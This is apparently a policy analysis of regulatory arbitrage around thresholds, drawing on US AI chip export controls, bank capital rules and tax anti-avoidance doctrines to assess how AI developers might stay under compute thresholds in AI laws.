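*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the 2023 amendments a success, because widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. Smuggling suggests that buyers could no longer get the chips they wanted legally. But the H20 was also a legal workaround, and the government eventually decided it was worth controlling.

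### From fixed limits to licence letters

The government restricted the H20 by letter, without amending the published limits. The bureau can tell a company directly that a particular product needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Nvidia received such a notice on April 9, 2025. According to the company's securities filing, which TipRanks quotes, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 chip.

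The H20 had earned Nvidia $4.6 billion in the quarter when the letter arrived, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). Designing a chip to a published limit is now riskier because a company can lose the market after it has paid for production.

The practice continued after the letters. Press reports in 2025 put one of the new limits at 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth. That September, Nvidia was selling another chip in China, the RTX Pro 6000D, with a reported 1,398 GB/s.

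Case-by-case decisions are also easier to reverse than a published rule. Three months after stopping H20 exports, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026, the government began reviewing H200 applications individually, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so its TPP is almost seven times that of the H20, which the government had blocked nine months earlier. Applicants can also put pressure on the deciding officials or their superiors. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

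### The position in late 2026

Published US limits still determine which chips need an export licence, but officials decide who gets one. China has its own import controls. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that more Chinese buyers had American licences but that deliveries were negligible. The first H200s arrived in August under Chinese import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November, Reuters reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why or for how long.

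Chinese companies had been using restricted chips over the internet, in data centers outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents a new rule, which took effect on November 19, as a way to stop companies from circumventing the export controls through remote access. The rule sets another numerical limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total.

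The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s have a combined total processing performance of 32 million, so a similar cluster would be well over the limit. But a company could stay under it by renting 750 such chips and do the same work in about five months instead of two.

The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and work as one. An operator might therefore keep two sites unlinked and rent out almost 12 million TPP at each. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether the sites count as linked, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers.

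### How far the comparison extends to AI models

Nvidia designed chips to fit each new limit within months, while the US government took a year to respond to the A800 and almost a year and a half to respond to the H20. If regulators of AI models rely on amending their thresholds, they should expect similar delays. The European Commission's power to designate individual models could work faster, much as the US government's letters to Nvidia did.

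The chips also show that companies designing to a limit look for performance they can cut without making the product much less useful. The A800 and H800 lost interconnect bandwidth, which engineers could partly work around. The H20 lost training speed just as inference was becoming more valuable. Compute thresholds for models have the same weakness as the chip limits, since they don't count inference either.

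But Nvidia had a much stronger incentive to stay under the limit than a model developer has to stay under a compute threshold. Nvidia couldn't sell Chinese buyers a chip over the limit, whereas a developer can still release a model over the threshold if it accepts some extra duties. The limit also applied to Nvidia's American competitors, so Chinese buyers couldn't lawfully buy a better American chip elsewhere. If a developer weakens its model to stay below 10^25 FLOP, its customers can switch to a competitor that went over.

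Nvidia could also confine the weaker product to one market and keep selling the H100 everywhere else. A model developer could similarly release a smaller model only in the EU, but that model would have to compete there with stronger ones. Avoiding a threshold is attractive mainly to developers that can stay below it without making their model much less capable, or whose customers don't need the strongest model.

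## What bank capital rules show

Economists have measured some of the consequences of regulatory arbitrage by banks. Much of that arbitrage concerned capital, the funding a bank gets from shareholders and doesn't have to repay. When loans go bad, shareholders lose their money before depositors do, so a bank with more capital is less likely to fail. Banks tend to want less capital than regulators do, because borrowing is cheaper.

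### The 1988 rule

In July 1988, central banks and supervisors from twelve countries agreed on a common minimum for international banks. Their agreement, the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), set it at 8 percent of a bank's assets, after multiplying each asset by a risk weight:

required capital = 8% × amount × risk weight

There were five weights, from 0 to 100 percent. The table shows the capital a bank needed for $100 million of lending to different borrowers. (OECD members are mostly rich countries.)

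| Borrower | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Government of an OECD country | 0% | None |
| Bank in an OECD country | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Households, secured by mortgages on their homes | 50% | $4 million |
| Private company | 100% | $8 million |

The committee conceded that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements". A loan to a very safe company and a loan to one close to bankruptcy both required $8 million in capital. Since the riskier loan pays more interest, a bank could increase its risk and its income without adding capital.

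Banks also make promises that don't appear on their balance sheets, such as agreeing to lend in the future. The committee thought it very important to cover these too, so it multiplied the amount of each promise by a conversion factor before applying the risk weight. The factor was 50 percent for lending promises that lasted more than a year and zero for shorter ones, including those of exactly one year, because the committee thought their risk was generally too low to matter.

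### Moving a loan off the balance sheet

That zero let banks hold a loan with almost no capital. Suppose a bank has lent a company $100 million and wants to avoid the $8 million capital requirement.

1. The bank sets up a conduit, a separate company with hardly any money of its own, and sells it the loan.
2. The conduit pays for the loan by selling commercial paper, which is short-term debt, to money market funds. The paper usually falls due within 30 days, and the conduit repays it by selling more.
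3. The bank promises to repay the paper if the conduit can't sell any more. It makes this promise for 364 days at a time and renews it every year.

The required capital is now $100 million × 0% × 100% × 8%, which is zero. If the promise had lasted two years, the bank would have needed $4 million.

Regulators distinguished this promise, called a liquidity guarantee, from a credit guarantee, under which the bank pays whatever happens to the loan. A credit guarantee needed the full $8 million. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank didn't have to pay if the loan was already in default, so in theory investors bore that risk. In practice they hardly bore it, as *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains, because contracts usually defined default by something that changes slowly, such as a credit rating or the share of overdue payments. Investors who heard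 bad news could stop buying new paper and collect their money from the bank within weeks, before the loan officially defaulted.

Banks usually saved slightly less than the full amount. Most conduits also had a credit guarantee for 5 to 10 percent of their assets, and banks had to hold capital against it, so a more realistic capital requirement for the example is $400,000 to $800,000.

### The 2004 change

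The energy company Enron had used similar vehicles to hide its debts before it went bankrupt in 2001. American accounting standard-setters responded by requiring banks to put many conduits back on their balance sheets. Without a change in the capital rules, the bank would again have had to hold $8 million in capital against the loan.

The four federal banking regulators decided this would be excessive. Their 2004 Federal Register rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance*, let banks permanently exclude conduit assets from the risk-weighted total. It also raised the conversion factor for short-term liquidity guarantees from zero to 10 percent, so the guarantee in the example required $800,000 of capital.

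The regulators acknowledged that such a guarantee exposes a bank to credit risk no matter how short it is. They had proposed a factor of 20 percent, but seven of the 13 comment letters called that too high, mostly suggesting 5 to 10 percent and citing banks' small past losses. The regulators largely agreed, but past losses were a poor guide because no crisis had yet cut off funding to most conduits at once.

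A guarantee qualified for the 10 percent factor only if it did not cover loans 90 days or more overdue, or securities whose rating had fallen below investment grade. Other guarantees had a factor of 100 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs* (2004). These conditions did little to shift risk to investors holding 30-day paper, who could usually leave before a loan was 90 days overdue.

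American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which set a minimum for capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights. The 2004 rule didn't exempt conduits from this ratio, so a conduit on the balance sheet still counted. But under the accounting standard, a bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet by selling the conduit's expected loss to someone else. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss in a default, and it was tiny because defaults had been rare. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that the notes banks sold for this purpose covered 0.1 percent of conduit assets, or $100,000 in the example. The bank kept the risk of any larger loss. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of paper and left less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet.

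### Who bore the losses

Acharya and colleagues collected Moody's reports on all 938 conduits the agency rated between 2001 and 2009. To test whether banks used conduits to save capital, they compared 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. They measured each bank's capital as a share of total assets rather than using the regulatory ratio, because banks were managing that ratio.

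Banks with less capital had more conduit commercial paper covered by liquidity guarantees. When a bank's capital share was one standard deviation higher, this exposure was lower by 10 percent of the bank's equity, compared with an average exposure of 25 percent of equity. Credit guarantees, which protect investors almost identically but don't reduce the capital a bank must hold, showed no such relationship. Some other advantage of conduits therefore can't easily explain the result. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

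Conduits were also barely profitable. Acharya and colleagues estimate that they earned banks about 0.10 percent of assets a year and that holding full capital would have cost about 0.40 percent, so the conduits would have lost money without the capital saving.

In August 2007, investors worried about American mortgages stopped buying new asset-backed commercial paper. The amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December, and banks had to honour their guarantees.

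| Type of guarantee | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share in default by end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity guarantee | $844 billion | 0% |
| Credit guarantee | $204 billion | 0% |
| Conduit may delay repayment | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| Conduit also has uninsured long-term debt | $104 billion | 16.6% |

Banks didn't publish the losses on most of these assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value. On that assumption, the conduits' sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, while outside investors lost $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. Commercial banks bore $51.5 billion to $154.4 billion of the sponsors' losses. The totals are rough, but the uneven split is well supported because it follows from which investors were repaid.

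Holding full capital against their conduits would have taken only 6 percent of the 30 largest bank sponsors' existing capital, but 80 percent for Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank. Sachsen couldn't meet its guarantees and needed a rescue within days. Acharya and colleagues accept that an 8 percent capital requirement would not have covered every possible loss, but think it would probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits at all.

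### A wider catalogue of techniques

David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described a range of regulatory arbitrage techniques in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). The simplest was cherry-picking, in which a bank kept the riskier loans within a risk-weight band and sold the safer ones.

A bank could also sell $100 million of loans to a vehicle and agree to cover the first $3 million of losses. If losses were unlikely to exceed $3 million, the bank had kept nearly all the risk, but American rules limited its required capital to the $3 million it could lose. If the vehicle made the loans itself, which Jones called remote origination, the bank had never owned them, so the same $3 million promise counted as an ordinary guarantee and needed only 8 percent capital, or $240,000. American regulators removed this difference in 2001. AI rules that depend on who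 trained a model create a similar opportunity for arbitrage.

Some protections for investors weren't legally guarantees. When banks sold credit card debt, for example, the contracts often required that investors be repaid early if losses rose, which left more of the later losses with the bank. Regulators proposed a capital charge for this in 2000 and again in 2003, but dropped it both times.

### Size thresholds

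Other American banking rules depend on a bank's total assets, including several thresholds set by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a bank that passes $10 billion faces examinations by the consumer protection agency, limits on the fees it earns from card payments, and annual stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession. Above $50 billion, banks also had to plan for their own failure and hold enough assets they could sell quickly.

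Banks clustered just below both the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) estimates from the size of these clusters that the rules cost banks 0.41 percent of annual profits at $10 billion and another 0.11 percent at $50 billion. For a $50 billion bank, the total is about $4.2 million a year. Even a modest cost can therefore affect a company's behaviour when it can easily stay below the threshold.

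Some of the clustering below the thresholds reflected real changes in bank behavior, not arbitrage. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and lending more slowly than other banks. But clustering alone doesn't show whether a bank stayed under $10 billion by lending less or by selling loans while keeping their risk, which makes it smaller only on paper.

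In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for automatic application of the stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, according to the American Action Forum's *A Measure of Regulatory Relief for Mid-Size Banks*. Congress also let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The following year, regulators replaced the single $50 billion category with four, so requirements increased in smaller steps. A Cleveland Fed study, *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring* (2026), found less clustering below $50 billion afterwards and new clusters below $100 billion and $250 billion. The clusters moved with the thresholds, which is good evidence that the thresholds caused them, although several banks still grew past the new thresholds.

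### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank shows the danger of setting a threshold too high. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the $50 billion line. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, which put it in the category with lighter rules. Sablik writes in *Tailoring Bank Regulations* that the Federal Reserve planned to drop certain liquidity requirements for banks in that category and to stress-test them every two years instead of annually.

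Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Those rules would have brought stress tests sooner too. The review also blamed the bank's managers and slow supervisors, so the higher threshold was only part of the cause. Lawmakers had raised the threshold to $250 billion, above the bank's size, and the bank didn't rearrange anything to stay below it, so this wasn't arbitrage.

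### Shrinking for the reporting date

A bank can also reduce its balance sheet just before regulators measure it. The world's largest banks must hold extra capital based on a score of their importance to the financial system, and parts of the score use year-end figures. Berry, Khan and Rezende, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in 2020 that the largest American banks lowered their scores by cutting derivatives contracts in the fourth quarter.

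Evidence from short-term lending suggests that regulatory arbitrage is harder when banks report average leverage. Benjamin Munyan's *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market* (2015) found that dealers owned by foreign banks withdrew about $170 billion from one American lending market at the end of each quarter. Many of their parent companies reported leverage for a single date. American banks reported averages, so shrinking for a day or two helped them much less.

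### The repairs and their weaknesses

Regulators first tried to make the risk weights more precise. Basel II, the 2004 revision of the 1988 agreement, tied many weights to credit ratings. American regulators had already adopted a 20 percent weight for top-rated securities backed by other assets. A bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of mortgages, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of top-rated securities backed by similar mortgages. The lower requirement depended on the rating agencies, which badly underestimated the risk of many such securities before 2007.

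Basel II also let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared banks' estimates with actual results using German data on individual loans. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, more so when they had more to gain. A supervisor may be unable to tell from a complicated model whether a low estimate is arbitrage or evasion.

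After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added two simpler limits. One is an international leverage ratio of at least 3 percent, which also counts promises off the balance sheet. The other, agreed in 2017, is an output floor, which requires the risk-weighted total from a bank's own models to be at least 72.5 percent of the total under the standard weights. The table shows what each limit would require for $100 million if it were the bank's only one.

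| Rule | Company loans | Government bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk weights of 100% and 0% | $8 million | None |
| Bank's own model, estimating weights of 40% and 0% | $3.2 million | None |
| The same model with the output floor | $5.8 million | None |
| Leverage ratio | $3 million | $3 million |

A bank has to satisfy both the risk-weighted rule and the leverage ratio for its whole balance sheet, so the stricter one determines how much capital it needs. If the leverage ratio is stricter, the bank can replace government bonds with company loans without needing more capital. The Basel Committee foresaw part of this problem in 1988, when it preferred risk weights to a simpler ratio partly because they did not discourage banks from holding low-risk assets.

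Once the output floor applies, a bank's capital requirement depends on the standard risk weights again. If those weights are the same for a safe company and a risky one, the bank has its old reason to choose the risky one.

### Lessons for AI thresholds

A rule with several measures is harder to game than a rule with one, but only if failing any one of them has consequences. A bank, for example, has to meet both of its capital ratios. South Korea's AI rules and the FRONTIER bill's large tier instead cover only cases that meet every test, so a developer can escape them by changing one fact, much as Nvidia avoided the 2022 chip rule by reducing only its chips' bandwidth.

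The measures also need different weak points. Before 2007, American banks could escape both capital ratios by keeping a conduit off the balance sheet. Similarly, adding a training-cost threshold to a compute threshold does little against distillation, which can reduce both figures for the student model. A capability test would be a better second measure.

Exclusions need regular review as well. In 1988, short-term promises to lend looked too minor to count, but by 2007 they supported most of a $1.3 trillion market. AI law similarly excludes the compute behind a teacher model and the compute a model uses to answer requests, and either could become more important as developers change their methods.

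The revenue tests in AI laws, where averages would mainly help, already cover at least a year, so a developer gains little by looking small on one day. Training compute is a running total, so a developer can't lower it later.

A bank with $10.1 billion in assets can sell $200 million of securities and fall below the $10 billion threshold the same day. An AI developer can't remove 2 percent of the training from a finished model, so it has to plan how to stay under a threshold before or during training, when it knows less about how capable the model will be.

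Many bank assets also have daily market prices, and losses on the rest eventually appear in a bank's accounts. Economists used these prices and losses to show that banks had kept the risk they appeared to have sold. AI models have no comparable price that reflects their capability or danger. If a developer stays below a threshold by training a model differently, a regulator can compare test scores but will find it much harder to prove that the model's capability and danger stayed the same.

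## What tax law shows

Tax authorities hold records on millions of people and companies near tax thresholds. Economists have used these records to estimate how much tax avoidance these thresholds cause. Courts and legislatures have also developed rules for disregarding arrangements that follow the letter of a tax law but defeat its purpose.

### Measuring avoidance around a notch

A notch is a threshold where the total burden jumps. Most income taxes avoid notches by applying each higher rate only to income above the threshold, but the compute thresholds in AI law are notches.

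Pakistan's income tax had notches too, and Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, used them to measure how taxpayers respond. A version of the study in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* gives the example of a self-employed person earning 500,000 rupees. One more rupee of income cost 12,500 rupees in tax, because the rate on the entire income rose from 10 to 12.5 percent. This created a range of incomes that nobody should want:

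width = (rise in rate × threshold) ÷ (1 − new rate) = 12,500 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 14,286 rupees

Someone who earned 514,286 rupees took home 450,000, the same as someone who earned exactly 500,000. Anyone who earned an amount in between would have taken home more by earning 500,000.

The method has four steps:

1. Count the taxpayers in each narrow band of income, here 500 rupees wide.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold and extend it across, to estimate how many people each band would hold without the notch.
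3. Measure the excess below the threshold and the shortfall above it. The people in the excess came from above the line, so the affected range ends where the two numbers match.
4. Count the people who remain in the range that nobody should want. They may not know the rule, or may be unable to adjust their income.

At the four higher notches Kleven and Waseem analysed, the excess of people just below the notch was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number expected in one income band. But 51 to 86 percent of the self-employed people in the range just above the notch had stayed there, even though earning less would have left them with more money after tax. To estimate the bunching if everyone could respond freely, Kleven and Waseem divided the excess by the share who did respond, which made it two to seven times larger. The cluster below a threshold can therefore be small even when the incentive to stay under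 it is strong.

Pakistan also taxed people under the harsher self-employed schedule if at least half their income came from self-employment. An earlier draft, Kleven and Waseem's *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), found more people than expected just below half. The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify AI models also depends on a share, so a company can respond by changing either of the two amounts used to calculate it.

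A regulator could look for a similar gap in AI. Suppose the upper tier's duties cost a developer $5 million and each extra 10^24 FLOP of training would earn it $2 million. The developer would then never choose a total between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. But Kleven and Waseem had about four million tax records, while few companies train models near the threshold, so a regulator would learn more by asking each of those companies how it chose its total.

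### French companies with 49 employees

As with the banks, a clear cluster of companies just below a threshold doesn't show how they got there. In France, a company with 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found far fewer companies with 50 employees than with 49. Companies were also more likely to stay at 49, where 12 percent had the same number of employees two years running, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52.

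Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost companies the same amount as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

Those headcounts came from companies' own tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated them from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that declared too few employees rose from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

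A false headcount on a tax return carried little risk, because it didn't affect the company's tax. But the declared headcount was often the only public figure, so employees and unions relied on it. The share of companies that had a works council or were trying to elect one jumped from around 25 to 60 percent when the declared number passed 49. Many companies had apparently avoided the duties by under-reporting their headcount rather than by staying small.

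This weakens but doesn't refute the 3.4 percent estimate, which assumes that companies above the threshold comply. Garicano and colleagues got similar results with payroll data, because their estimate depends mainly on there being fewer companies of every size above the threshold, not on the spike alone.

If AI developers' declared compute totals ever cluster below 10^25 FLOP, a regulator will likewise have to find out which developers changed their training and which reported falsely. Cloud billing records could help, much as payroll records did in France.

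### Redesigned products and disputed labels

*Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) distinguishes thresholds that depend on a quantity from those that depend on a characteristic. Jerusalem's property tax had a quantity threshold. In one zone in 2010, a flat of up to 120 square metres was taxed at 40.68 shekels per square metre, and a larger one at 54.70 on its whole area. Slemrod repeats an anecdote about people who bought two adjacent flats and knocked down the wall between them. Being taxed on two flats of 100 square metres instead of one of 200 would have saved them about 2,800 shekels a year.

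Indonesia's lighter tax on motorcycles led manufacturers to develop a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars more heavily than panel trucks, a "truck" with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon came on the market.

A dispute about such a label can be expensive even when everyone agrees on the facts. Britain charges no value added tax (VAT) on most food, but taxes potato crisps and similar products made from potato. Procter & Gamble argued that Pringles, which were only about 42 percent potato, did not fit that description. A tribunal rejected the argument in 2007, the High Court accepted it in 2008, and the Court of Appeal rejected it in 2009. About £100 million in past tax and £20 million a year depended on the outcome. A developer and the European Commission could argue just as long about whether a model is "general-purpose", and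 the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time a court decided.

### Substance over form

American courts trace their power to disregard a transaction's label to the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares she wanted to sell. If the company had passed her the proceeds, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, as Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* recounts, her company created a second company in September 1928 and transferred the shares to it three days later. The second company issued all its stock to Gregory, dissolved within days and handed her the 1,000 shares, which she sold at once. Formally, this was a corporate reorganization, which the tax code treated more favourably.

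The Court agreed that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by lawful means. But the second company had done no other business and was never meant to, so the Court held that this was not the kind of reorganization Congress had in mind. The test is whether the transaction, apart from its tax motive, is what the statute was meant to cover. One weakness of the test is that judges have to infer what the legislature meant. Another is that a better-advised taxpayer can keep the second company open for a few years and give it some real work.

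### Combining the steps

Under the step-transaction doctrine, a court treats a series of formally separate steps as one. In *Minnesota Tea Co. v. Helvering* (1938), a company had received cash that was tax-free if it went to shareholders but taxable if it went to creditors. The company gave the cash to its shareholders, who had agreed to pay its creditors. The Supreme Court taxed the money as if the company had paid the creditors itself.

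Courts have since used three tests. The strictest is whether the parties had a binding commitment to take the later steps when they took the first. Another is whether they intended the final result from the start. The third is whether the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones. These tests can give different answers in the same case, which makes outcomes hard to predict. Courts also generally refuse to invent steps that never happened, so the doctrine works best when the steps left after ignoring the unnecessary ones form a complete transaction.

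### The economic-substance statute

In 2010, Congress wrote a related doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) sets out its two requirements. Apart from any effects on federal income tax, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it. A transaction that fails either requirement loses its tax benefit.

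The taxpayer also pays a penalty of 20 percent of the underpaid tax, or 40 percent if it didn't adequately disclose the transaction. On $10 million of underpaid tax, that is $2 million or $4 million, and good faith is generally no defence. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, a 2025 case about payments to supposed insurance companies, the Tax Court upheld the 40 percent penalty. According to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025), the court held that disclosure counts only if the taxpayer makes it when filing the return. AI law could borrow this idea by requiring developers to disclose unusual arrangements in advance, which would give the regulator a chance to object.

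The statute applies only where the economic substance doctrine is "relevant". Congress didn't define that word, and courts disagree about what it means. In *Patel*, the Tax Court treated relevance as a separate question to answer first. Five months later, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit took a broader view in a case about Liberty Global, a telecommunications company. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* explains that the company had used a gap between the starting dates of two tax provisions. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* reports that the court denied a $2.4 billion deduction, holding that the doctrine is relevant whenever a taxpayer mechanically uses the tax code to get a benefit Congress didn't intend.

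The court judged the company's plan as a whole, even though some of its steps were basic business transactions, according to Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine*. The company had also conceded that the first three steps neither meaningfully changed its economic position nor served a substantial non-tax purpose, according to PwC's *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global*. That concession made the case easier, and an AI developer would rarely have to make a similar one.

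### Britain's double reasonableness test

Britain enacted a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. It applies if a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement was abusive, meaning that entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even if a judge finds an arrangement unreasonable, the taxpayer wins if another sensible person could defend it as reasonable.

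The tax authority must prove abuse, and must first consult an independent panel. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel considered a scheme in which a company rewarded staff with gold bullion to avoid employment taxes, and found it unreasonable. Since 2016, the law has also provided for a penalty of 60 percent of the tax advantage.

These safeguards protect ordinary planning, but they limit the rule to extreme cases. AI is a new field, and experts disagree about what a sensible training method is, so a developer could nearly always find a respectable engineer to defend its choice.

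### The EU principle of abuse of law

The EU's principle comes from its Court of Justice and isn't confined to tax. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had exported potato products to Switzerland and collected an EU export subsidy. The goods cleared Swiss customs and came straight back on the same transport. The Court held that a national court could find abuse if two elements were present:

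- an objective element: the company met the formal conditions, but the purpose of the rules was not achieved
- a subjective element: the company intended to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially

The Court applied similar reasoning to VAT in *Halifax* (2006). Halifax, a British bank, was building call centres and could recover less than 5 percent of the VAT on the work, so it routed the construction through subsidiaries that could recover all of it. The Court held that such a scheme is abusive if the tax advantage is contrary to the purpose of the law and objective evidence shows that obtaining it was the essential aim. The authorities may then treat the transactions as if the abusive part had not happened. But the principle doesn't apply where the activity has some explanation other than the tax advantage, and a finding of abuse isn't enough by itself to justify a penalty.

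The Court has also accepted some deliberate choices between legal systems. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had registered a company in Britain, where it did no business, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The Court held that this was not in itself an abuse.

Enforcement of the AI Act's general-purpose rules began only in August 2026, so any argument for applying the principle there has to start from cases in other areas of law, such as those about starch and call centres. In the earlier example, a developer joins three models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each with a router and sells them as one product. For the objective element, the Commission would have to show that the product poses the risks the upper tier was written for. For the subjective element, it would need evidence, such as internal messages, that the developer split the product mainly to stay under 10^25 FLOP.

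The developer would have a fairly weak defence if it replied that it had claimed no subsidy or deduction and had simply not met the condition for a duty, because escaping a costly duty is also an advantage. It would do better to argue that the AI Act deliberately attaches these duties to models and not to products, or that three small models were cheaper to run. *Halifax* suggests that even if the Commission won, it could impose the duties but would need a clearer legal basis for a fine.

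The principle would add little for a single capable model below the threshold, because the Commission can designate the model without proving why the developer kept it small.

### A training run divided between two affiliates

Suppose a group wants to train a model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations. One affiliate trains it with the first 8 × 10^25 and sells the weights to another, which adds the remaining 8 × 10^25. In the EU, splitting the training this way has no effect, because the compute used to produce the reused weights still counts toward the total. California's SB 53 adds affiliates' revenues together but doesn't expressly add their compute. If only a company's own compute counts, neither affiliate is a frontier developer.

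American courts developed these doctrines for tax, and a California court wouldn't automatically apply them to an AI law. The table shows how a court that did reason this way might see two versions of the arrangement.

| What the court would ask | Division on paper | Working division |
|---|---|---|
| Does each affiliate do real business? (*Gregory*) | No. The first exists only for this run and closes afterwards | Yes. Each has its own staff, budget and customers |
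| Would the first stage make sense without the second? (step transaction) | No. The group agreed the sale before training began | Yes. The first affiliate also licenses its model to others |
| Is there a real economic change and another substantial purpose? (section 7701(o)) | No. The same engineers use the same chips | Yes. Several products share one base model |
| Could anyone reasonably defend it? (UK) | Probably not | Yes |
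| Was escaping the duties the essential aim? (EU) | Probably | Hard to prove |

The working division is easy to defend because it saves money. Training three specialised models separately would take the group 4.8 × 10^26 operations in total, while sharing a first stage reduces that to 3.2 × 10^26. At the chip prices used earlier, the difference is worth about $225 million. A court would readily accept that saving as a business purpose. In *Gregory* and *Liberty Global*, by contrast, the transactions had little purpose apart from saving tax.

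A careful court could still consider the engineering separately from the company structure. The $225 million is a reason to train in two stages, but not to split the stages between two companies, since two teams in one company could have done the same work. The group would need another reason for the split, such as outside investors in one affiliate.

The court wouldn't have even this option with distillation, or with a smaller model that reasons for longer, because the training method itself lowers the compute count and there is no artificial step to remove. The court would have to compare the model with a larger one that the developer never trained. That would be much like adding an invented step to a transaction, which tax courts refuse to do.

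### The economic case and the objection from certainty

In *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (2002), David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defends these doctrines on the ground that effort spent on avoiding tax produces nothing of value. If a company pays advisers $30 to avoid $100 of tax, it gains $70, the government loses $100, and society wastes $30. A doctrine that makes such schemes fail lets the government raise the same revenue with less waste. He argues that it should therefore extend as far as it raises money with less waste than the alternatives, such as higher tax rates.

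His earlier *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) concerns how much work it takes to write rules. If courts apply every rule literally, taxpayers search for odd combinations that the drafters missed, and the legislature has to add a new rule for each one. If courts can also fall back on a general standard, the rules can stay simple and cover only common transactions. This fits Kaplow's advice to use rules for frequent situations and standards for rare ones.

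The argument applies only partly to AI. Forming a company just to hold half a training run is pure waste, like the $30 paid to advisers. But a doctrine broad enough to also penalise cheaper training methods, which aren't waste, would discourage useful research.

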